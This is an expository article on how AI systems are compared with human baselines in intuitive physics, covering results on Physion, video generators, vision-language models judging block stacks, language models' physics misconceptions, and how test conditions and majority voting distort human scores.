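Li and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA 2 does well when the layout of the scene shows the answer and badly when the answer depends on a chain of events. The domino result and DINOv2's performance both fit this explanation. DINOv2 processes each frame as a separate still image, yet it did about as well as V-JEPA 2 on dominoes and cloth. The rolling and sliding result is weaker evidence, because results on some of the videos with ledges depend on how the computer rendered them.

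The researchers also looked for signs that the disagreement comes from predicting what happens next. In about 38 videos, the objects were already touching when the clip stopped, so no prediction was necessary. V-JEPA 2 and people disagreed on 10.5 percent of these, compared with 26.8 percent of the rest, but that 10.5 percent is only four videos. Separately, information about what happened after the clip stopped helped predict where models and people would disagree, while information about the visible part did not. This is also only suggestive, because the correct answer depends on what happens after the clip stops.

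Li and colleagues kept the models frozen and trained only the small network that answered the contact question. V-JEPA 2 may therefore contain physical information that this network didn't learn to use, and a different way of extracting answers might produce different errors.

V-JEPA 2 also disagreed with people on Physion++, the sequel to Physion in which outcomes depend on hidden properties such as mass and friction. It was right 70 percent of the time but disagreed with the human majority on 50 percent of the videos, as often as random guessing would. The procedure differed from the one used for Physion, so the two disagreement rates are not directly comparable.

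### Videos that fool most people

On the hardest fifth of the Physion videos, where fewer than half of the people were right, people averaged 30.7 percent and V-JEPA 2 averaged 50.4 percent, about what guessing would give. Because people scored well below chance, they must have tended to choose the same wrong answers.

Li and colleagues selected these videos because people did badly on them, which slightly exaggerates the human failure. If 100 people guessed at random on every video, the share who were right on each one would typically differ from 50 percent by about 5 points. The videos that fell below 50 percent would average about 46 percent. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the drop from 50 to 30.7 percent.

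The illusion need not come from false beliefs about physics, since a blocked view or a finely balanced outcome can mislead most people too.

Random guessing would also have beaten people by 20 points on these videos, so V-JEPA 2's lead doesn't show that it understands physics better than they do. The human majority was wrong on every one of these videos, so a system that copied it would score zero, while a system whose mistakes were unrelated to people's would score about 73 percent, the same as V-JEPA 2's overall score. V-JEPA 2 scored between the two, which suggests that some of the same videos are hard for both it and people. Across all the videos, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for V-JEPA 2 was 0.38.

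### How alike are two people?

V-JEPA 2's kappa of 0.48 looks very low next to the 0.91 between two groups of people, partly because each group's answers were the majority answers of about 50 people. Taking a majority hides most of the differences between individuals. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer the same answer to each question. Two groups of 50 would almost always have the same majority, so their kappa would be close to 1. Two individuals would agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.36 if "yes" and "no" are equally common.

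A fairer comparison for V-JEPA 2 is how often one person disagrees with the majority. The published averages are enough for a rough estimate. On the hardest fifth of the videos, the majority was wrong and individuals agreed with it 69.3 percent of the time. To average 74.2 percent overall, individuals must have been right on about 85 percent of the other videos, where the majority was right too. The typical person therefore agreed with the majority on

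0.2 × 0.693 + 0.8 × 0.85 ≈ 0.82

of the videos and disagreed on 18 percent. V-JEPA 2 still disagreed more often, at 26.4 percent, but the gap is about 8 points. Using the 4.8 percent disagreement between the two human groups would make it look like 22.

Correcting for accuracy has the opposite effect. The human majority was right on about 80 percent of the videos. If V-JEPA 2's majority was right on 75 percent, its error consistency with people was about 0.25, roughly half its kappa. The same correction lowers the figure for the two human groups only from 0.91 to about 0.85.

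Individuals can differ a great deal in which questions they get wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports that among ten people doing a visual grouping task, error consistency between pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 and averaged 0.49. The task did not involve physics, but it shows that comparing majorities could give very different results from comparing individuals.

### Objects that hang in the air

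The familiar human errors about falling objects concern the path or speed of the fall, but AI video generators sometimes fail to make the object fall at all. For *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) filmed a ball, a cube and a spinning top being dropped. They had six generators continue the video from the moment of release, giving them either the recording up to that point or just its last frame, along with a text description of what had happened so far. In the real recordings, the fall typically took 0.20 seconds.

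| Generator | Clips in which the object fell and landed | Typical delay before the fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 94% | 1.73 s |
| Google Veo 3.1 | 94% | 0.94 s |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 33% | 0.23 s |
| PhyWorld | 31% | 0.22 s |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0% | – |
| MAGI-1 | 0% | – |

In a typical Runway clip, the object stayed up for more than eight times as long as the whole fall should have taken. The fall itself took nearly the right amount of time, 0.25 seconds for Runway and 0.21 for Veo. When the recording instead stopped as the object hit the surface, Veo showed a new release in 17 of the 48 clips.

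Some of the delay may come from the input, because Runway and Veo got only a single frame, which shows no motion. But 15 people who got the same frame and description most often predicted what really happened, although their answers varied. A test that measured only the speed of the fall would not show this difference between people and the generators.

### Human-like biases about stacks

Vision-language models share some human tendencies when they judge stacks. Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, asked nine open-weight models whether computer-generated stacks of two to six objects were stable. The models were correct only 51 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 78 percent for human experts.

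The researchers scored each open-weight model from −1 (leaning strongly towards "unstable") to +1 (leaning strongly towards "stable"). All nine models scored lower on stacks with large visible offsets than on neater ones, and most also scored lower on taller stacks. Tall and short stacks in the test might have differed in other ways, so the researchers took stacks of two cubes and made them two or three times as tall without changing the horizontal offsets, which left the mechanics essentially the same. The table shows four models' scores on these stacks.

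| Model | 2 cubes | 4 cubes | 6 cubes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.99 | 0.62 | −0.35 |
| InternVL3-78B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Gemma3-27B | −0.15 | −0.52 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The InternVL and Gemma models judged taller stacks less likely to be stable, but the Qwen models showed no consistent height bias. Han and colleagues suspect that the models learned this bias from real-world images. Tall things in such images are often less stable, so treating height as a sign of instability would be reasonable for a model, as it is for a person.

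The models only partly resemble people. People tend to judge barely stable stacks as unstable, whereas several of the models leaned heavily towards "stable", though less so for tall or crooked stacks. One of these, InternVL3-38B, scored 0.97 even on stacks with large offsets. Han and colleagues also compared the models with general human tendencies rather than with people's answers to each stack, so a model could, like people, judge tall stacks less stable and still disagree with them about many particular ones.

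An earlier study, *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025), did compare answers to the same towers, using photographs of real stacks of two to four wooden blocks. People judged the towers' stability correctly 65.6 percent of the time. Of the five models, only GPT-4V gave answers related to people's, and these explained about 7 percent of the variation in human judgments. The corresponding figure for individual people compared with the human average was 35 percent. This comparison uses individuals, so it avoids the problem with the kappa of 0.91, and people still resembled one another far more than GPT-4V resembled them. However, GPT-4V dates from 2023 and performed only slightly better than chance.

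### Do language models repeat students' misconceptions?

Language models learn from text written by people, which includes many physics errors. The first version of ChatGPT made some typical beginners' mistakes. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave it the Force Concept Inventory, the multiple-choice test of intuitive mechanics. It answered 18 of 30 questions correctly. Some of its wrong answers implied that pushing a moving object sends it straight in the direction of the push, regardless of how it was moving before. Others implied that the object doing the pushing exerts the greater force.

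In *AI and the FCI* (2023), researchers told ChatGPT to answer 23 questions as a novice would, but it mostly failed to reproduce students' common mistakes. The students' most common answer was wrong on 13 of the questions, and ChatGPT chose that wrong answer on only four. Random guessing among the five options would have matched two or three.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, found a clearer resemblance with a much larger set of questions. They tested ten models, with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, on 3,202 four-option questions, 636 of them about physics. When models answered by letter and were wrong, they picked the students' most popular wrong answer 49 to 59 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing at random among the three wrong answers. The figure fell to between 39 and 44 percent when the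 researchers instead measured how likely each model was to produce the text of each answer. They did not report the physics questions separately, so the results may be weak evidence about physics misconceptions in particular.

Newer models make fewer such mistakes. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested each model 30 times on each of 21 questions about relative motion. The questions had not appeared online, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

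| Respondent | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode off | 73% |
| 267 first-year physics students | 62% |

(With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 scored about 85 percent.)

In ten cases, a model gave the same wrong answer to a question on more than a quarter of its attempts, and that answer was never the students' most common wrong answer. In another ten cases, a model erred less often, and in seven of these its most common wrong answer was also the students'. The sample is small, but it suggests that models resemble students more in their occasional errors than in their persistent ones.

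The models also failed more uniformly than students. In one question, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat travels along it. The drone's speed relative to the boat must be greater than its speed relative to the bank. About 84 percent of students got this right, but GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option on all 30 attempts, that the question couldn't be answered without knowing the speeds.

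When researchers ask language models to reason from false physics, the models tend to revert to correct physics. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models had to work within Aristotle's account of motion. They succeeded in 6 of 15 trials and failed the rest because they brought in Newtonian ideas. Students often do the opposite, falling back on impetus-like ideas after a course on Newtonian physics. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that models playing students with a misconception tend to abandon it at any hint of correction. Such models would be poor substitutes for real students in a human baseline.

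### Failures of seeing and failures of physics

A person or vision-language model that wrongly says a stack will stand may have misjudged the blocks' positions or may not know how balance works. Tufino and colleagues distinguished between these causes by asking the models to describe the picture, reason about the physics, and then answer, and by judging each part of the response separately.

Most of the errors began with the picture. In its answers to the drone question, GPT-5.2 described the drone as flying partly along the river instead of straight across, and then applied correct physics to the wrong layout. Turning on its reasoning mode made almost no difference. It did help with questions on which the physics had been at fault. On one about a pendulum in free fall, GPT-5.2 improved from 60 to 100 percent. (A written description may not reflect how the model reached its answer, as the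 researchers acknowledge.)

Han and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about stacks by reading the models' explanations. The models rarely got the number, colour or rough position of the objects wrong, but they often missed small offsets between layers, which can decide whether a stack stands. They also made errors of physics and logic. Some reasoned that a stack must be stable because it wasn't moving, although the instructions said the picture showed a single moment.

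Other studies test perception with separate questions. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) wrote 8,000 questions about real videos for *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*. Some are about how objects move, and others are about what a person is trying to do and how that will change the scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 27 models, got 57 percent right, while 11 trained annotators averaged 91 percent.

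For 200 of the questions, the researchers added a simpler one about something a viewer must notice to answer the original, such as whether an object was present. Six of the seven models got 70.5 to 86 percent of the simpler questions right, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points more than on the originals. The smallest model did about equally badly on both. Failing to recognise what was in the video therefore can't explain most of the larger models' errors.

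It doesn't follow that the remaining errors were failures of physics. A model can notice that a ball is present but misjudge where it is or how fast it is moving. Two raters, with a third to settle disagreements, sorted 300 errors from three of the models by their main cause:

| Cause | Estimated share of errors |
| --- | --- |
| Losing track of where or when something happened | 28.8% |
| Confusing viewpoints, such as the camera's left and a person's left | 23.7% |
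| Predicting the physical outcome wrongly | 14.2% |
| Failing to recognise something | 12.1% |

The two largest categories fall somewhere between seeing and physics. Neither knowing Newton's laws nor having a sharper picture would help a model that mixes up two viewpoints. Reasoning about people's goals did not seem to cause extra difficulty. Gu and colleagues compared closely matched questions about the same videos, including pairs on motion and intention. Three models' scores differed by only 4 to 8 points between the two sides of the pairs, which could be due to chance, but there were only 50 such pairs.

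A model can give the right answer about a scene it has misperceived. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, gave six vision-language models extra questions about videos from Physion and Physion++. Some tested perception of the relevant objects, and others tested motion and positions. GPT-4o answered the main question correctly 56.0 percent of the time when it passed all the perception questions and 54.4 percent when it failed at least one. The largest difference was for OpenAI's o1, which scored 60.1 percent when it passed the motion and position questions and 48.6 percent when it did not. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often get the right answer for the wrong reasons. A simpler explanation is that models scoring close to 50 percent on yes-or-no questions get many of their right answers by luck, which the extra questions can't predict.

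Models can also fail to use information they have extracted from a picture. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on several block-tower tasks. After training on stability judgments, it got at least 94 percent of new ones right. The researchers could read a tower's stability from the model's internal activity. But models trained on one task did not reliably do well on others, even when the pictures and physics were similar. For example, a model that had learned to judge stability did poorly at moving a block from the floor onto the middle of the tower.

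Whether models fail mainly at reading the picture or at the physics also depends on the pictures. The questions by Tufino and colleagues used hand-drawn scenes, some in perspective, and misreading them was the main problem. In Ferrara's DominoBench, which uses tidy diagrams, giving three Claude models the relevant calculation helped them much more than giving them exact coordinates. A person and a model with the same score on either test could be failing for different reasons, so clearer pictures might help only one of them.

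## Do people and AI systems sit the same test?

People and V-JEPA 2 did almost equally well on Physion's contact question, but their preparation differed. The small network that produced V-JEPA 2's answers had trained on about 8,000 labelled scenes. Each participant saw 150 clips, but had also spent a lifetime among objects that roll, fall and collide. Such differences can hide an ability or make up for the lack of one, so people and models with equal scores may still differ in ability.

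### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish a system's *competence*, which is what it is able to do, from its *performance*, which is what it does under particular test conditions. A native English speaker who gets lost in a long, tangled sentence still knows English grammar but has run out of working memory. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should consider this kind of explanation before they conclude from a machine's odd mistake that it lacks an ability.

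Developmental psychologists already try to remove demands unrelated to the ability they are testing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers measure only where babies look, they find that babies stare longer at a box that hangs in midair. In other cases, an easier test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

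A test score can overstate or understate ability. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay adapted from a 2025 talk, Melanie Mitchell describes puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. When three AI models produced the right grid from a text version, they stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people, so their accuracy overstated how well they found the rule. The models did badly with pictures instead of text, but in some of those cases they stated the right rule and then misjudged the size of the grid.

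### Firestone's three kinds of fair comparison

Firestone recommends putting people and machines under matching constraints, and gives an example of each way to do it.

- **Limit the machine like a person.** Tiny changes to a photograph, too small for people to see, can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. The altered cat then looked doglike to people too, and people who saw it briefly called it a dog.
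- **Limit the person like a machine.** Some networks label meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one remembers that they have to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of the same labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each side a suitable version of the task.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to get worse only gradually, but the researchers had selected the patches for people. Networks showed the same sudden drop with patches selected for networks.

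A difference that remains after such adjustments is more likely to be a real difference in ability. For example, in *The Pulse of Motion* (2026), vision-language models had to estimate a video's true frame rate from the way things move. These models usually keep only some of the frames, which disrupts the timing, so the researchers also gave them the video as 128 separate images in order. The models failed badly both ways, so dropped frames can't be the whole explanation.

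### What can differ in a physics test

The table lists common differences and the side each one tends to favour.

| Condition | Common difference | Favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viewing time | People see a short clip at normal speed, while a model can process each frame for as long as it needs | Machine |
| Replay | People answer from memory, while a model still has the frames available | Machine |
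| Frame rate | People see smooth motion, while many models receive a few frames a second | People |
| Resolution | Many models shrink the picture, while people may have a small screen and no zoom | Whoever gets more detail |
| Practice | A model may train on thousands of labelled scenes | Machine |
| Feedback | People may see the outcome after each answer, while models usually don't | People |
| Instructions | People may get explanations and examples, while a model gets a sentence or two | People |
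| Incentives | People may rush or lose interest if the pay is low | Machine |
| Answer format | A model may have to reply at once with one letter, while people can think first | People |

These are only tendencies. For example, feedback made no difference to people's accuracy with block towers. Instructions can also put people at a disadvantage, as in IntPhys, where participants didn't know what kinds of impossible event to look for.

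Frame rate matters especially for physics because motion is visible only across frames. *KilometerVision* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about videos, varied the frame rate and resolution for models but not for people, who watched at 30 frames a second and scored 71.3 percent. *PhyGround* (2026) reports that three models judging the physics of videos gave similar ratings at one, two, four and eight frames a second, but warns that four frames a second may miss fast events. At that rate, frames are 0.25 seconds apart, so a fall of 0.20 seconds, typical of the objects that Arriaga Santana and colleagues filmed, could happen entirely between two frames.

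The choice of frames can matter as well as the number. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tests both. In one condition, the models see only the first frame, the last frame and one in between. The researchers also asked 18 people to help choose representative frames to see whether a better selection would improve the models' answers.

### How much the viewing conditions matter

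HumanVQA, published in November 2026, is the most careful measurement so far of how test conditions change a human baseline, although its questions are about still images in general and not physics.

Kang and colleagues began by checking 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original experiments may still have been careful, but readers cannot reproduce their conditions.

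The researchers then took 96 questions from each of ten tests and reduced each question to two possible answers. The main experiment had 100 online participants. Another 20 people were tested in person and 33 answered questions with the original options, for a total of 153. Each online participant answered 240 questions, spread over four viewing conditions, and different people saw the same question under different conditions. A patterned image followed every picture to stop people from processing it further. The last column of the table shows how many of the 20 models scored higher than people on the same questions.

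| Time with the image | Question first appeared | Human accuracy | Models ahead of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 13 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% | 13 |
| As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% | 7 |
| As long as they liked | Before the image | 81.0% | 6 |

Whether seven of the models scored above or below humans therefore depended on how the people had viewed the images. Knowing the question in advance raised people's scores by 5.2 points when they could look freely but by only 1.8 when they had 80 milliseconds, presumably because that was too little time to search for the relevant details. The gap between the worst and best conditions also varied by test, from about 7 points to 24.

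The answer format also affected accuracy. On 192 questions from four of the tests, restoring the original two to five options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26. Much of that drop is expected, because guesses became less likely to succeed. Enlarging the images had a small effect, 2.7 points between the smallest and largest sizes.

Kang and colleagues recommend the condition with the question first and no time limit as the standard, since it is closest to how models usually take these tests. They don't regard 81.0 percent as the limit of human ability. People typically looked at the image for only two or three seconds even when they could take longer, and they couldn't zoom in. On V\*, a test about small details in large images, participants scored 60.6 percent in this condition, while the test's original report gave a human score of 98.95 percent. The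 two figures are only roughly comparable, because the original covers all the questions with all their options. The models also had to reply with a single letter and no written reasoning.

When Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each condition, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse, the models' answers came no closer to people's. The models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 for people. Giving one model, Qwen2.5-7B, less image information lowered its accuracy from 88 to 76 percent. But this did not seem to reproduce the effect of a glimpse, because the model's errors overlapped most with those of people who had looked freely before reading the question, not those of people who had only glimpsed the image.

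The 14-point range may not carry over to physics videos, where people have to follow motion and predict what comes next. But V-JEPA 2 is only one point behind people on Physion, so an effect a tenth as large could put it ahead.

### Comparing machines with an idealised person

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) argues that critics often hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Buckner calls this bias *anthropofabulation*, which means defining an ability by human examples and then exaggerating how well people perform. For example, a developer who sees a model draw a curved path out of a spiral tube might conclude that it lacks an ordinary human grasp of motion, although about half of the students in the 1980 study drew one too.

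Buckner questions the complaint that neural networks need far too much data. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000. But Buckner thinks we undercount human experience. We might count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. People need about 10 to 12 images a second to see motion as continuous, so ten minutes contains 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner suggests the total is in the tens of thousands.

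That number is hard to interpret because successive views of a toy are nearly identical, so an infant learns much less from them than from the same number of different toys. The same counting rule has to apply to machines, since a model trained on a ten-minute video gets thousands of frames from it. Buckner's argument gives reason to doubt that the infant learned from "one example", but it doesn't show that people and networks learn equally efficiently.

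*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) makes a related argument about language models, describing a study in which people beat them at grammar questions about deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen later put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

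Limits on reasoning can hide an ability too. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that must answer immediately to a student doing mental arithmetic, and one that can write out its steps to a student with pen and paper. In physics, GPT-5.2 did better on the relative-motion questions with its reasoning mode on. In other cases the obstacle is inside the model. One small network had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with it until further training removed them. The researchers had to look inside the network to discover this, because no change to the questions would have revealed it.

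Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a successful method just because people don't use it. In their view, a model that reliably predicts collisions by solving equations is competent at predicting them, even if people imagine the collision instead. They accept human abilities as a starting point for studying models, but not as a list of requirements.

### When a difference is part of the ability

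Matching the conditions for people and AI systems can go too far, because some of the differences are what the test is meant to measure. The clearest case is learning from few examples. In one experiment that Firestone describes, image-recognition networks had to learn to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. Giving people a million examples would make the conditions more equal but would remove the difference that makes the result interesting.

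Buckner would answer that people had seen shapes all their lives before they saw the six examples. That is true, but how much it matters depends on the claim. The number of examples a system needed doesn't matter if the claim is that it can tell same from different. If the claim is that it learns new relations as quickly as people do, the number is central to the result, and researchers should give people and the system the same number of examples and describe what each knew beforehand.

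Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to remove unnecessary causes of fatigue, since algorithms don't get tired. They make an exception when the aim is to find out whether an algorithm can outperform people on tiring work.

It isn't always obvious whether a model fails a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because it lacks another skill the test requires. Mitchell reports that GPT models got much worse at letter puzzles (if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *pqrs* become?) when she and Martha Lewis rearranged the alphabet, while people did about as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models' reasoning by analogy was not robust. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, a separate skill that the models performed badly.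 A similar dispute could arise over block towers, where vision-language models often miss small offsets between layers. Seeing the offset is a separate skill from knowing how balance works, but a robot that stacks boxes needs both.

People can also explain away every failure by suggesting another unfair condition. A claim of hidden competence is worth little if no result could count against it, so the suggestion has to be specific enough to test. In DominoBench, for example, one could have blamed the models' errors on the pictures, but giving the Claude models exact coordinates helped only a little.

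### A clip that stops before a collision

Suppose a ball rolls across a carpet towards a block, slowing down steadily, and the video stops after 1.5 seconds. The viewer has to say whether the ball will hit the block. The front of the ball moves like this:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance (cm) | 0 | 55 | 100 | 135 | 160 | 175 | 180 |

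The ball covers 10 centimetres less in each half-second than in the one before, and would come to rest 180 centimetres from the start. The block is 170 centimetres from the start in one version of the clip, so the ball hits it, and 190 centimetres away in the other, so the ball stops short.

At 30 frames a second, a person sees 45 frames. A model that gets only the first and last can work out an average speed of about 90 centimetres per second, but not that the ball is slowing, so it would have reason to predict a hit in both versions. Three evenly spaced frames would be enough to reveal the slowing. But if the frames come from 0, 0.5 and 1.5 seconds and the model treats them as evenly spaced, the ball appears to speed up, travelling 55 centimetres and then 80. The model could then get the answer wrong even if its physical reasoning is sound.

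Matched conditions might look like this:

| Condition | People | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video | All the frames, at normal speed | The same frames, with the time of each |
| Replay | As often as they like | All frames stay available |
| Resolution | Full size, with zoom | Full size |
| Question | Before the video | Together with the video |
| Instructions | Nothing else touches the ball, and the carpet is the same throughout | The same text |
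| Practice | Ten other clips with their outcomes | The same ten clips and outcomes |
| Feedback | None during the test | None during the test |
| Answer | Yes or no, with no time limit | Yes or no, after as much reasoning as it needs |

Incentives have no real equivalent for a model. The researchers could pay people a bonus for each correct answer and include a few very easy clips to check that they are paying attention.

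Practice is the hardest condition to match. A model that answers in text can take the ten practice clips as part of its prompt, but V-JEPA 2 can't answer the question until researchers train an additional network. Ten clips may be too few to train that network, so the best option is probably to report V-JEPA 2's accuracy after ten clips and after several thousand.

A second round could give both people and the model the four distances up to the cut as numbers instead of a video. If the model failed with the video but succeeded with the numbers, its difficulty would be measuring the motion rather than extrapolating it. This version would need a new human baseline, because people would be doing arithmetic instead of watching a ball, and their accuracy could change as much as it does between drawing and catching.

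All of this assumes that the claim is about predicting the outcome, however long that takes. If the claim is that a robot can anticipate collisions as they happen, speed is part of the ability being tested. With the block at 170 centimetres, the ball hits it about 0.8 seconds after the video stops, so people and models would both have to answer before then. A model that needed half a minute of reasoning would fail, even if its prediction was right.

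## Which human baseline suits which claim?

Even when people and an AI system take a test under the same conditions, the human results can support only some claims about the system. Four claims are common, and each needs a different standard.

| Claim | Standard | What to find out about people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can solve this question | Some people succeed by more than luck | Whether the same individuals succeed repeatedly |
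| The system gets the physics right | Physical ground truth | Only whether they find the question clear |
| The system does as well as a certain group of people | The spread of scores in that group | Each person's score |
| The system reasons as people do | People's answers to each question, errors included | Each person's answer to each question |

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" systems, which share people's errors and uncertainty. A system can be one without being the other.

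### Solvable questions

A question can be solvable even if people usually fail it. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) gave members of the public puzzles made of coloured grids. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle in the final set, and at least two solved it, so every puzzle is solvable. But people succeeded on only 66 percent of the test grids they attempted.

The number of people tested also affects the baseline. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of an earlier set of these puzzles, had about ten people try each one. For 98.8 percent of the puzzles, at least one person found the solution. Testing more people would have raised that figure, even if they were no better at the puzzles.

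People are unlikely to fill in a whole grid correctly by luck, but lucky guesses are a serious problem with yes-or-no physics questions. If ten people each toss a coin to answer, at least two will be right 99 percent of the time. To show that people can solve the curved-tube problem, researchers could give the same person ten versions of it, with "yes" correct in half of them. Someone guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

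Kang and colleagues point out that the published human scores for three of the image tests they studied were meant only to show that the tasks were solvable. Such scores are poor estimates of how well people usually do.

### A test with 20 illusions

The earlier example of a 100-question test shows how the claims differ. Each person has a 90 percent chance of being right on each of the 80 ordinary questions, but only a 30 percent chance on each of the 20 illusions. The average score is 78 percent.

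Three AI systems take the test. System A has the same pattern as people, system B is right 78 percent of the time on both kinds of question, and system C is always right. The table compares their answers with those of a typical person, assuming that mistakes are independent within each kind of question.

| | Ordinary | Illusions | Overall | Same answer as a typical person | Same answer on the illusions |
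| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another person | 90% | 30% | 78% | 77% | 58% |
| System A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 77% | 58% |
| System B | 78% | 78% | 78% | 66% | 39% |
| System C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 30% |

Only system C can be said to get the physics right. Systems A and B both match the average human score, but B makes more than twice as many mistakes as people on the ordinary questions and makes up for it by beating them on the illusions. B's match with people therefore depends on the mix of questions, and on a test with no illusions it would score 12 points below them.

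Only system A's results fit the claim that it reasons as people do. Its error consistency with a typical person, which corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, is 0.34, the same as another person's. For B and C it is zero. Overall agreement would not show this difference, because C agrees with a typical person slightly more often than another person does. C disagrees on most of the illusions but makes up for it on the ordinary questions.

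Even system A may not reason as people do, because different processes can produce the same answers. Ying and colleagues recommend starting from a theory of the ability and working out how answers should change when the task changes, such as when a tower's margins get wider.

The Physion results of Li and colleagues show a similar split. People averaged about 31 percent on the hardest fifth of the videos and 85 percent on the rest. V-JEPA 2 averaged about 50 and 79 percent, which puts it between systems A and B.

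### One average, two kinds of crowd

An average score of 30 percent on the illusions could come from very different groups of people. Each person might have a 30 percent chance of getting each illusion right, or 30 percent of people might get every illusion right and the other 70 percent get every one wrong.

| | Everyone wavers | Two camps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score on the whole test | 78% | 78% |
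| Typical individual scores | 71% to 85% | Around 72% or around 92% |
| People who score below 78% | About half | About 69% |
| Same answer when asked the same illusion twice | 58% | 100% |

A system that scores 78 percent is in the middle of the first group. In the second group, it outscores more than two-thirds of people, even though its score equals the group's mean. Supporting the claim that a system "does as well as people" therefore requires individual scores as well as the mean.

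Ying and colleagues make a similar point with The Dress, a photograph that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. The pooled answers look like uncertainty, although most individuals are sure of what they see. In Gilden and Proffitt's collision experiments, most students likewise kept choosing the same disc as the heavier one.

*Physion* compares models with a "human zone" that covers the middle 95 percent of people's scores. A second zone, for agreement between pairs of people, sets a standard for the claim that a model answers as people do. In 2021, some models given the objects' exact positions matched people's accuracy on many types of scene. None fully reached the agreement zone, and their predictions were unrelated to people's on the videos that fooled most people.

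*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes replacing the "average human" with a scale for each ability. Almost everyone succeeds at level 0, and each higher level corresponds to a much smaller share of people. The scale would show more clearly which people a system has matched, but illusions fit it badly. Preschoolers do better than older children on the curved-tube problem, so success on a question that most people fail doesn't always indicate greater ability.

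### What majority voting does

The table shows what a majority vote does to the human score on the 100-question test if everyone answers independently.

| Number of voters | Ordinary questions | Illusions | Whole test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 80.0% |

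Majority voting removes random errors on the ordinary questions but makes the shared error on the illusions almost certain. The group's total score rises at first because there are four times as many ordinary questions as illusions. With five voters, the majority already gets nearly all the ordinary questions right, so adding more voters only lowers the score on the illusions, and the total falls towards 80 percent.

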